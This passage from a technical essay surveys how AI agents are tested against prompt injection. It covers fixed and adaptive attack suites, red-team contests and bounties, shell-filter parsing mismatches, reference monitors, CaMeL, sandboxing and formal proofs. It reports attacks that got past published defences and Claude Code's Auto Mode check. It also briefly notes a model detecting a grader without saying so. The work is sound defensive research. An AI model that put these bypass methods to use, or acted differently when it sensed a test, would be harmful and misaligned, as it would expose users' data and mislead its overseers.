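Developers have good reason to run suites of fixed attacks, because an agent that falls for one has a proven fault and a careless attacker is likely to copy a published text. A near-perfect result shows that the agent withstands the texts in the suite and probably close variants of them. That result becomes less informative over time because the texts are public, researchers wrote them with earlier models in mind, and developers train new models on similar ones. Damianakis and Psounis argue that as models improve, a fixed suite increasingly measures how stale its texts are. They also sort prompt injections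 into six classes by how the attacker builds the text, and report that the usual agent benchmarks cover only two to four of them, so a model could get a perfect score while being defenceless against a class the benchmark omits.

Developers have begun to drop the older suites for this reason. Anthropic has retired one called Agent Red Teaming because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the same problem with commonly used robustness tests.

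The successors are larger and more realistic. *INFUSE* (2026) pairs 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios and reports 41,824 attack runs across 19 models. A substantial share of the attacks worked, models rarely refused openly, and greater capability did not by itself make models more robust. Gray Swan instead renews its attacks through a recurring public contest. Reflection, an AI developer that took part, lists rounds from late 2025 to August 2026 in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Renewing the attacks keeps a test suite useful for longer, but each edition becomes a fixed target once it is released.

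*RAISED* (2026), a paper on a method for training agents to resist injection, restricts its result to static attacks, meaning texts that the attacker chose without reference to the defended model. It describes resistance to any other attack as an open question.

### Attacks designed for the target

An attacker designs an adaptive attack with knowledge of the defence, usually by trying a text, seeing how the agent responds and revising it. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how much difference this makes. It tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had done best on AgentDojo.

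Red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) from the British institute helped the team write new attacks using a random subset of the workspace tasks. The team then tested the attacks on tasks it had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the travel, chat and banking environments, which the team hadn't used to write them, so an attacker may not need to know much about an agent's environment.

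Both figures came from the same model. A report of the 11% figure would have been truthful, but a customer who took it as the risk from a competent attacker would have underestimated that risk by a factor of seven.

CAISI also tested repeated attacks on five injection tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when staff attempted each attack 25 times. If every task had been equally vulnerable, 25 attempts would have brought the average close to 100%, so some tasks must have been much harder for the attacker than others. The tasks also differed in how much harm they would do. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The average over all five tasks is therefore a poor guide to how often the ransom attack would succeed.

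The broadest study of adaptive attacks came nine months later. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to succeed. Three of the four methods were automated searches for a successful attack text, which scored each attempt and used the score to improve the next. The fourth was a public contest with over 500 participants.

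Most of the twelve had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues got above 90% against most of them:

- Spotlighting marks the trusted parts of the prompt and tells the model to attend to those. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's built-in attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, and the adaptive search more than 95% of the time against both.
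- MetaSecAlign trains the model on examples of attacks. Its reported rate on AgentDojo was 2%, and the adaptive rate was 96%.
- Four detectors, which are separate models that flag suspicious text, did little better. Three let through more than 90% of the attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.
- MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that recur. The search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how MELON worked and 95% of the time with that knowledge.

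On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken at all, leaving aside how much effort it would take. They gave their attackers generous computing resources and, in some cases, information that a real attacker would lack, such as a detector's confidence score. They also warn that rates for different defences aren't comparable, because they tested each one roughly as its designers had. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also reports that fixed suites understated the risk, though not by a factor of fifty. It compares the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate over all the defences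 was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a second small model, the gap was 11.5 points.

Tests that give an attacker hundreds of tries and show him the result of each may be unrealistic. Anthropic says this about its own adaptive tests, since a real attacker usually doesn't know the system and risks detection with every failure. The objection is fair for a company that monitors its agent and keeps its workings hidden, but weaker for open-source agents, where the attacker can read the permission rules and practise on his own copy. Security engineers generally assume that the attacker knows the design, because it tends to get out anyway.

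A failed adaptive attack is also hard to interpret. *RAISED* tested its trained model with an automated attacker that learns only from its successes. The attacker had none, so it had nothing to improve on. *RAISED* leaves these runs out of its results, rather than reporting a 0% success rate under adaptive attack, on the grounds that a failed search is not evidence of robustness. Nasr and colleagues take the same view of all such tests. They say the most an evaluation can do is try as hard as possible to break a defence and fail.

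### Results for current models

The best current models are much harder to hijack than the ones in the 2025 studies. Gray Swan's benchmark for Anthropic's card used 1,130 attacks found by contestants that worked on several models. Only 0.2% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer. Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had some, so this difference probably didn't favour Anthropic.

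These were still attacks that existed before the test. For the adaptive part, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, in coding and in the use of a graphical interface, and attacks from professional red teamers in web browsing. The results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning were these:

| Setting | Tries per scenario | Tries that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once | Scenarios broken with added safeguards |
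|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In the coding row, the attacker failed on more than 99% of tries but still broke a third of the 40 scenarios. If the same number of successes had been spread evenly, they would have broken about 27. The weakness is therefore concentrated in certain situations, and a developer would want to know which. For the coding tests, Shade had practised on earlier models but not on Opus 5, and an attacker who practised on Opus 5 might do better.

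The added safeguards work outside the model. In all three settings, one program inspects what the tools return before the model acts on it. In browsing, a second program also blocks dangerous tool calls. Attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 81 of the 129 browsing scenarios without these programs and in one with them. Judging by that drop, an agent's resistance depends at least as much on the harness as on the model, and scores don't carry over between the bare model and the product.

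The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* rightly treats the zero in the last row as a big advance. It also notes that OpenAI conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an Auto Mode setting, in which an automatic safety check replaces most requests for the user's permission. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Auto Mode against prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. In August, the researcher Johann Rehberger designed an attack on Auto Mode that succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries.

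Both results can be right. The zero-failure formula puts the failure rate below about 0.4% after 720 clean runs, but only if future attacks resemble those in the 72 scenarios, and Rehberger's didn't. The 60% to 80% figure is imprecise because Heaton's account is second-hand and the sample was small, but the exact rate hardly matters once a working attack exists.

Independent tests of newer models gave widely different results. Damianakis and Psounis ran their own automated attacker and three others against Claude Haiku 5.5 on AgentDojo. The most successful broke 6 of 97 scenarios, and AgentDojo's fixed attack broke 4. On Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, the two strategies of Damianakis and Psounis's attacker together broke 70.6% of scenarios. The small gap between the fixed attack and the best attacker on Haiku could mean that the model is robust even to attackers who adapt. It could also mean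 that the attackers were weak, since the team used a single open model both to write its attacks and to judge them.

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker measures how often attacks on a model succeed within 15 attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists rates of 2.3% and 2.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind, and 94.3% for Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. People who connect an open-source agent to a model of their choice may therefore face anything from a small risk to a near certainty of a successful attack, but the agent's own test suite gives the same results for every model because it uses a scripted one.

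Comparisons between developers' own documents are less reliable. After the release of Opus 4.8, VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents and found that they don't report the same things. Even one developer's figures vary with the setting. Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 tries in a constrained coding environment, but with a graphical interface a single try succeeded 17.8% of the time, as the first table above shows.

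### When the filter and the shell disagree

An attacker's choice of input can also defeat ordinary code in which no model takes part. Many agents can run commands in a shell, the program through which a user or another program gives an operating system written instructions. To keep this safe, the harness often passes each command through a filter that compares its text with a list of forbidden patterns. The unit test looks like the others:

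```
test "refuses a forbidden command":
    assert command_filter(forbidden_command) == REFUSE
```

The programmer can write a hundred such tests, reach full branch coverage of the filter and kill every mutant without ever running the command. In use, the shell receives the text that the filter has approved and interprets it by its own elaborate rules. The filter uses a simplified version of those rules, so where the two differ, it can mistake the text for a different command from the one the shell runs. *GuardFall* (Ben Simon, 2026) describes this fault as a mismatch between the text that the guard inspects and the command that gets executed.

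A unit test can't expose this because it runs only the filter, not the other component that reads the text. The programmer also writes the expected answer with the filter's interpretation in mind.

Adversa AI, the security firm where Ben Simon did this work, found the fault in 10 of 11 popular open-source agents, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026). GitLab's *GHSA-5f9p-f3w2-fwch* (2026) describes a case in OpenClaw, where a parsing mismatch in the test version of its Mac companion app let commands bypass the list of permitted commands under specific settings.

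An integration test can check the filter and the shell together. It passes a command through the real filter, runs whatever the filter approves in a real shell inside a disposable container, and checks what changed there. If the filter approved a command as harmless and a protected file is gone, the test fails, regardless of what the filter's author believed about the text. The integration test can therefore catch errors that the unit test misses, but somebody still has to supply the commands.

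### Ways to find inputs nobody thought of

Developers have four established ways to test inputs they would not think of themselves. The first, fuzzing, suits the shell problem well. A fuzzer can generate huge numbers of command texts, feed each one to both the filter and an isolated shell, and report every case where the two disagree. Developers don't need to know what an attack looks like, and the fuzzer can run unattended for days. Fuzzing does require an automatic oracle, and here the disagreement between filter and shell serves as one.

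Fuzzing is much less effective against the model. Running a whole agent is so much slower and more expensive that testers can try only thousands of inputs instead of billions. Random changes to a sentence also seldom turn it into a persuasive instruction. Nasr and colleagues observe that algorithms alone rarely find the best attacks on computer systems, except when the attack is a fairly simple search, as in fuzzing. Even on ordinary code, fuzzing is never finished, as SQLite's developers found.

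In red teaming, people or trained programs try to make the agent do a particular forbidden thing. This is the closest a test can come to the worst case, because a red team looks only for inputs with a high p(x). Developers can run automated red teams on every release. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an attacking model, to find weaknesses in its other models before they are widely released.

Automated attackers tend to repeat what has already worked, though. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis gave two strategies the same 529 tries per scenario against the same model. One refined an attack already known to be strong, and the other went through a catalogue of 34 techniques. The refining strategy broke 67.0% of the scenarios and the catalogue strategy 42.9%, but the refining strategy succeeded with only 20 of the techniques, compared with 31 for the catalogue strategy. A red team can thus have a high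 success rate and still leave many techniques unexplored. *AutoPI* also cites a Google result for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which held out in 60% of scenarios against a general adaptive attacker. When Google confined the attacker to one family of techniques, the model held out in only 36%. The general attacker could have used the same techniques but evidently didn't make full use of them.

Public contests add attacks devised by many different people. In the one behind Gray Swan's benchmark, 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and 8,648 succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports that every model was successfully attacked at least once, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. To count as a success, an attack also had to meet conditions on concealment. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale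 Red-Teaming Competition* recommends contests chiefly for models that already withstand the known fixed attacks. The contestants could see the full conversation, which favours the attacker, but few of them are likely to have had as much at stake as a criminal with a real target. Surviving a contest shows only that an agent withstood those contestants during that period.

Once a red team has found an attack, the developer can add it to the regression tests, which check whether a later change brings back an old fault. The contest data suggest keeping attacks that worked on the most robust models. Dziemian and colleagues found that these attacks worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, whereas attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Attacks collected from an old, weak model are therefore a poor test of its successor.

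More past attacks don't automatically give better protection, either. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers let two automated tools attack the same small model, then retrained one copy on each tool's successes, 7,132 attacks from one tool and 4,282 from the other. Against three attacks that neither copy had seen, the copy trained on the larger collection failed in up to 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in up to 11. The larger collection seems to have consisted mostly of rewordings of a few tricks. With only 40 tasks, chance could account for a good part of the difference, though the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The experiment concerned training, but a test suite can presumably grow in the same way, so a suite of thousands of attacks can contain only a dozen distinct ones.

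Bug bounties pay outsiders for the faults they report. Their clear advantage over the other methods is that outsiders can attack the product people actually use, with its harness, permissions and safeguards. Reflection is taking part in a three-week public bounty that Gray Swan runs on production agents, and is sponsoring it with other leading developers. Reflection calls this the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind, but as a sponsor it has an interest in saying so. Anthropic reported bounty results in earlier system cards, but the bounty for Opus 5 was still in preparation when its card came out. Bounties often run late because outsiders need something close to the finished product to attack. If a bounty produces few reports, the agent may be strong, the prize may have been too small, or somebody may have found a fault and had more to gain by not reporting it.

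Contests and bounties use human attackers and judges, but the target is still a model, which may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic found that Opus 5 said it suspected a test less often than its predecessors did, but analyses of its internal workings detected cases where it was aware of a grader without mentioning it.

Each of the four methods adds inputs that the developer wouldn't have written, and a sensible project uses all of them. They can't cover every possible input, because the email agent reads free text and there is no limit to the emails somebody could send it. An attacker can also read the published results, and the regression tests if the project is open source, and then write something that isn't among them. The attachment rule in `may_send` doesn't have this weakness, because it limits where files can come from and go to and doesn't depend on recognising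 an attack.

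## Enforcement outside the model, and proof

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties if the guarantee doesn't depend on the model. She puts the rule in a small piece of ordinary code between the model and the tools, and writes it to cover every output the model could produce. A planted instruction can then change what the model requests but not which requests the code allows. Her tests only have to cover the possible tool calls, which have a fixed and fairly simple form. If the code is short enough, she may be able to prove that it follows the rule for every input.

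### The reference monitor

Security engineers call such code a reference monitor. James Anderson set out three conditions for it in a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force. Every relevant action must pass through it, the programs it guards must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

`may_send` is clearly small enough, but whether it meets the other two conditions depends on the rest of the harness. A calendar tool that attaches files without calling `may_send` would break the rule that every action passes through the monitor. If a later release let the agent write files, including the list of approved recipients, a planted instruction could get the agent to add a stranger to the list, and `may_send` would correctly allow the next email to that stranger.

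The file can also change after `may_send` checks its path and before the mail tool opens it. If another program replaces it with a link to the payroll in that time, the agent sends a file that `may_send` never checked. The usual fix is to open the file first, check the location of the open file, and attach that same open file.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules such a monitor can enforce. The monitor watches a single run and stops it just before a forbidden step. It can base that decision only on the steps so far, so it must also stop every other run that begins with the same steps. Every run it rejects therefore has a bad prefix, so the rule it enforces is a safety property. It can't enforce a liveness property such as "Dana eventually gets the budget", or a hyperproperty such as noninterference.

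A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. "Dana gets the budget within thirty seconds" is a safety property, but stopping the agent after twenty-nine seconds doesn't get the budget to Dana. The monitor has to be able to prevent the bad event, and `may_send` can't prevent Dana from forwarding the file once she has it. `may_send` also differs slightly from Schneider's monitor, because it blocks one action and lets the run continue. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later showed that monitors that can suppress or insert actions can enforce some properties that aren't safety properties.

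### The email agent's rules in a monitor

The monitor already enforces the attachment rule. It can just as easily redact a fixed list of passwords from the log, because code can do both by comparing text exactly.

Approval by a person needs more care. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, describes agents and their monitors in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. For 25 small example agents, Dongol proves or refutes that planted instructions can leak only what the agent's task would have let an attacker learn anyway. In one example, the user approves a reply, but the approval covers the agent's next email, whatever it contains. An injected call that arrives before the reply uses up the approval to send private data to the attacker, so the monitor refuses the real reply.

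In another version, the approval covers only the exact text of the reply. An injected call then succeeds only if the private data happen to match that text. Dongol proves this version secure against an attacker who sees only the messages, but not against one who can also time them, because the reply arrives one step early when the texts match. The leak is tiny, but it shows that a security proof for an agent has to specify what the attacker can observe.

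A monitor can't enforce "the agent ignores instructions found in documents", because no single event breaks that rule. It can limit the damage with what Dongol calls a fence:

```
when the agent first reads content from outside:
    withdraw every tool that a planted instruction could misuse
    do not restore those tools for the rest of the run
```

Dongol proves that a fence in this position is enough for every possible plan and every way the attacker might make the model respond, under three assumptions. Each planted instruction triggers only one call, the attacker sees the messages but not their timing, and when the model obeys doesn't depend on the secrets. The position matters because if the agent reads Alder's quote, then Birch's, and only then gives up its email tool, an injected call can go out before the fence is in place.

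The drawback is that the email agent could no longer read Alder's offer and send Dana a summary of it. Dongol points out that a monitor that refuses everything is also secure by this definition, so developers have to check separately whether the agent still completes its tasks. Dongol's theorem also covers only agents whose plan is complete before they read anything untrusted, so it doesn't apply to the email agent, whose model chooses each call after seeing the result of the last one. The rule "no email after reading outside content" would still hold if every call passed through the monitor.

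"The agent discloses nothing confidential" is the hardest rule to enforce, since it concerns the meaning of the text. The monitor could use a second language model to judge meaning, but the monitor would then be neither small nor predictable. The alternative is to judge text by its origin, so that no text derived from Birch's quote may go to Alder. This is stricter than the manager needs, since it would block a harmless "We have received another offer" if that information came from the quote. But code can check it, provided the harness has a record of where each piece of text came from. The email agent's harness has no such record, because everything goes into one prompt and the model's output could depend on any of it.

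### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that keeps track of where data comes from by never giving untrusted text to the model that chooses the actions. CaMeL develops Willison's idea of dividing the work between two models. Suppose the manager asks for a summary of Alder's offer to be sent to Dana.

1. A privileged model receives the manager's request and the list of tools, but none of the files. It writes a short program that carries out the request.
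2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. When it reads the quote, it labels the contents with their source.
3. A quarantined model reads the quote and writes the summary. It has no tools and can only return a value, which carries the label of the quote.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels of the arguments with a policy. It refuses the call if, for example, text from Birch's quote is on its way to Alder.

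The program from the first step might look like this:

```
quote   = read_file("alder-quote.pdf")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this offer", quote)
send_email(to: dana, body: summary)
```

The planted line in Alder's quote reaches only the quarantined model, so it can't add a second email to the program. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this control flow integrity, meaning that the planner fixes which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. A planted line can still change the content of the values, for example by distorting the summary that Dana gets. If the program contains "if the offer is below 40,000, accept it", a false price in the quote can determine whether the agent accepts. The policy can block some of these effects because the interpreter records that the value came from Alder, but blocking all of them would mean never acting on what a supplier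 writes.

CaMeL's policy checks reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with three tries at each. With the checks off, it completed 32 of 48 tries using GPT-5.2 and 34 using MiMo-v2.5, an open model from Xiaomi. With the checks on, it completed 18 with either model. Sixteen tasks are too few for precise percentages, but the same thing happened on the Slack tasks, where CaMeL with its checks completed only 7 of 21. Garby and colleagues conclude that the restrictions make many tasks impossible.

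The same reruns suggest that separating the two models provides most of the protection. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs with the policy checks off and in none of 588 with them on. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the program for the user's task would never call. The checks stopped only a handful of attacks and nearly halved the number of completed tasks, but these figures may understate their value. The attacks came from the benchmark, and an attacker who wrote texts specifically for CaMeL would aim at the paths that only the checks protect.

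The labels themselves can also go wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter labels a variable as secret only if the program actually assigns it under a secret condition. A program of this form would therefore leak:

```
low = true
if birch_price > 40000:
    low = false
if low:
    send_email(to: alder, body: "Hello")
```

If Birch's price is 35,000, the interpreter skips the assignment and `low` keeps its public label. The greeting goes to Alder, and its arrival reveals that the price is no more than 40,000. A model given only the manager's request would rarely write such a program, but a guarantee has to cover rare programs too.

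A second leak comes from the code around the interpreter, which retries a program when the policy blocks it. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each retry can reveal one more bit. Defences that separate only instructions from data have another weakness. Most of those tested in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) failed against text that imitates trusted data, such as a forged sender's name.

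### Operating-system-style isolation

CaMeL controls what the model can cause through its plan, while isolation limits what the agent's programs can reach on the computer, whatever they try to do. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent to an operating system, with the model as an untrusted user, tools as the system calls through which programs request access to files and devices, and the harness as the kernel, the core that grants or refuses those requests. Operating systems stay secure even when a user runs a malicious program, and the paper argues that harnesses should too, even when an attacker controls the model's output.

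The researchers tested four open-source agents on 16 attacks, using the recommended settings where possible. OpenClaw was the ordinary case, and IronClaw is a rewrite of the same idea with security as its main goal. Nanobot keeps its core below 6,000 lines, and Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container. Some attacks came from a person with permission to message the agent, and others from a malicious skill, a third-party add-on. Before each test, the researchers restored a virtual machine to a clean state. A monitoring tool in the machine's kernel detected events such as forbidden file writes, so the result didn't depend on the agent's text output. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three tries.

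| What the attacks aimed at | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running injected or downloaded commands | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Data of other users, other skills and the agent's memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent's code and settings, and secrets on the computer | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Sending messages and fetching web pages | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
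| Logs and security audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All attacks that applied | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

In the third row, the three agents with some form of sandbox blocked almost every attack on the host computer, while OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, blocked none. But a container around the whole agent doesn't separate the people who use it, so NemoClaw failed every test in the second row. On all four agents, one user could obtain another's secret. That would be a serious problem for a company that shares one assistant among its staff, but it matters little to a manager who is the agent's only user.

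Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with other models. With GPT-5.5, the number of successful attacks fell from seven to six on IronClaw and from 16 to 5 on OpenClaw. OpenClaw's code was the same, so the difference came from the model's refusals. The researchers hadn't adapted their prompts to GPT-5.5 for the OpenClaw tests, so a more persistent attacker might get some of the 11 failed attacks to work. IronClaw's results are more useful to someone choosing an agent because they depend less on the model.

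### Permission manifests for tool servers

Many agents get their tools from separate programs called tool servers, which they reach through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A local tool server usually runs with all the permissions of the person who started it, so a weather tool can read that person's private files. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system modelled on Android's app permissions. Each server comes with a manifest, a short file that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the network. When the agent starts the server, the user chooses which folder and web address it may use. The server then runs in a container that blocks all other access to files, the network and stored credentials.

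Nobody had written manifests for the thousands of existing servers, so Bühler and colleagues had a language model draft them from the source code of 296 popular servers. They sent 96 of the drafts to the servers' developers. About 71 developers didn't reply. Of the rest, 17 accepted the manifest as correct, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The headline accuracy of 80.9% is therefore 17 out of the 21 manifests that developers either accepted or rejected. Separately, two of the researchers wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand, and the generated ones matched them on 787 of 816 permissions. Most of the differences were missing permissions, which would make a server fail without making it dangerous. Six were permissions that the server didn't need.

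According to the manifests, about 83% of the servers need outgoing network access and 74% need to read files, so at least 57% need both. A server with both permissions could leak a file, so protection depends largely on which folders and addresses the user approves.

In tests with deliberately malicious servers, AgentBound blocked nine attacks, including ones in which the server secretly switched to a different web address. It added less than a millisecond to each operation and a few tenths of a second at start-up. It couldn't stop attacks that stayed within the permissions. For example, one tool's description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another account, and a different tool with permission to make transfers would then carry out the theft. `may_send` has the same weakness, so it lets Birch's quote go to Alder.

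### Machine-checked proof

A developer who has put a rule into a small monitor can try to prove that the monitor follows it. For `may_send`, the statement could be:

```
for every call and every policy,
    if   may_send(call, policy) == ALLOW
    then for every path in call.attachments:
         inside(full_path(path), policy.project_folder)
```

The proof is that the function returns ALLOW only on its last line, which it reaches only if the loop has found no path outside the folder. This covers all 10^180 paths of 100 characters, and all longer ones, without running the function. For larger programs, people make mistakes in such arguments, so they write them in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step.

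The policy language Cedar, from Amazon Web Services, is a good example of how this works in practice. Applications usually scatter their permission rules through their code, but *Cedar* (2024) describes a language in which developers write the rules separately and a common engine decides each request. For the email agent, the rules might be:

```
permit(principal == Agent::"mail", action == Action::"attach", resource)
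when { resource in Folder::"project" };

forbid(principal, action == Action::"attach", resource == File::"birch-quote")
when { context.recipient == Person::"alder" };
```

Cedar is simple enough to translate completely into logic, so a tool can prove that a rewritten set of rules allows exactly the same requests as the old set. That would help with agents whose safety rules change between releases. Amazon's platform for running agents, Bedrock AgentCore, can check tool calls against Cedar policies at a gateway outside the agent's code.

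*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team checked the engine. They wrote a simplified version of it, called a model, in the proof assistant Lean, and then proved, for example, that the model denies a request if any `forbid` rule applies or if no `permit` rule does. The model has about 1,700 lines and the proofs about 5,700.

Customers run a different program, about 15,700 lines written in Rust for speed and better error messages. The team judged that tools for proving Rust code correct weren't yet good enough for this, so it generates random policies, data and requests, runs both versions on them and looks for differences. Each test runs for six hours a day, and most try millions of inputs in that time. The team also tests some properties of the Rust code directly, especially in the parser, which has no Lean model.

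| Method | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the model and proving properties of it | 4 | The program that checks policies for errors never finished on some inputs |
| Comparing the model with the Rust code on random inputs | 10 | The two versions measured the length of a text differently |
| Checking properties of the Rust code on random inputs | 11 | The parser misread certain text patterns |

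Random testing found more bugs than proof did, though it also covered much more code, and some of its finds were harmless differences in names. In at least one case, the error was in the Lean model rather than the Rust code. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that the random tests missed. One was the endless loop in the table, which the generator was very unlikely to trigger because so few inputs cause it. Five others were in parsers and programming interfaces that had no Lean model.

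The most instructive of the nine mistakes was in the Rust version of the `in` operation, which decides whether one item belongs to another. The email agent's first rule above depends on that operation. The proofs were about the Lean model, so they couldn't rule out a mistake in the Rust version, and the random comparison never produced an input that exposed this one. Developers have since fixed all nine.

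### Bugs in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems that keep data consistent across several computers and that their designers had proved correct. The team found the bugs by reading the code and running tests, and some of them crashed servers or returned wrong results. None were in the protocols by which the computers agree with each other, which the proofs covered and which programmers find hardest to get right. Most were where verified code met unverified code, such as the code that handles files and network messages, because the proofs relied on false assumptions about how the unverified code behaved. The others were in the specifications and the verification tools.

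So proof removed the bugs it was meant to remove, a strong result that few test suites could match. But "verified" applies to a specific statement about specific code under specific assumptions, and people easily take it to describe the whole product.

A mistake in the specification can be hard to notice because the proof still succeeds. The theorem about `may_send` uses the function `inside`, so it remains true with the careless version of `inside` that accepts `/work/project-private`. To catch this mistake, the proof would have to define "inside the folder" separately from the code, and somebody would have to get that definition right.

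A sound proof about the harness doesn't rule out all harm. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in a language of their own. They wrote the language's interpreter in Lean, and their theorems describe the same interpreter that runs the agent, so there is no separate production version to compare with it. They proved that untrusted data can't influence protected actions unless a program explicitly permits it. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with one describing a payment to himself. The program let the file's contents determine the payment because the user's request required it. Without that permission the attack failed, but so did some legitimate tasks. CaMeL also failed on this request, and its designers consider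 that failure outside what CaMeL is meant to prevent.

### Tests for a proven monitor

A developer with a proof still has to test its assumptions. Dongol lists seven, including that every tool call and every read goes through the monitor, that a refusal has no effect the attacker can see, and that outsiders can't write to sources the agent trusts. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers violates the last assumption. An integration test with a scripted model can try a forbidden action through each tool and check that nothing happens, but someone has to read the code to check that the test doesn't miss a tool.

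The places where proven code meets the rest of the system need the most testing. For `may_send`, that means comparing `full_path` with the operating system's result on thousands of generated paths, including links and unusual characters. If the proof is about a model, as with Cedar, the developer also has to compare the model with the shipped code, and again after each change to either.

Ordinary examples are the best test of the specification because a manager who can't read a proof can read them:

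```
assert may_send(send_email(to: alder,
           attachments: ["/work/project/birch-quote.pdf"]), policy) == REFUSE
```

This test fails because nobody wrote a rule about which supplier may see which quote. The theorem about attachments wouldn't have revealed the omission, since it covers only the attachment rule.

The developer also has to run ordinary tasks with a live model to see how much the monitor interferes with them. If it blocks half of the manager's requests, people will probably soon turn it off. She also needs red teams to test for attacks that the rules still allow, such as a planted line that persuades the model to leave Birch's lower price out of the summary.

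## What makes a published security claim checkable

The manager didn't write the email agent, and she is unlikely to rerun its tests or check a proof. She has to decide whether to trust it based on what its developer publishes, such as a README (the introductory page of a code project), a security page and perhaps some blog posts. Most security claims there are descriptions of the design, test counts, measurements or absolute promises. Each kind can be false in a different way, so she needs different evidence to check each one.

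### Designs, counts, measurements and absolutes

A design claim describes how the software works. In *SafeClaw*, the GitHub user linuxdevel writes of a coding assistant that "every tool execution is sandboxed". A single tool that runs outside the sandbox would disprove this, and anyone can look for one because the code is public. But a true design claim may still leave out what matters to the user. NemoClaw's container, for example, did not separate its users from each other.

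A count is usually the easiest claim to check and the least informative. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party guide to Microsoft's open-source software for checking agents' actions against a policy, reports "13,000+ tests". Anyone can refute that figure by running the suite and getting a smaller number. Even an accurate count depends on how the testing tool counts. The permission table with 36 cases counts as one test if a single test loops over all the rows, and as 36 if the tool reports each row separately.

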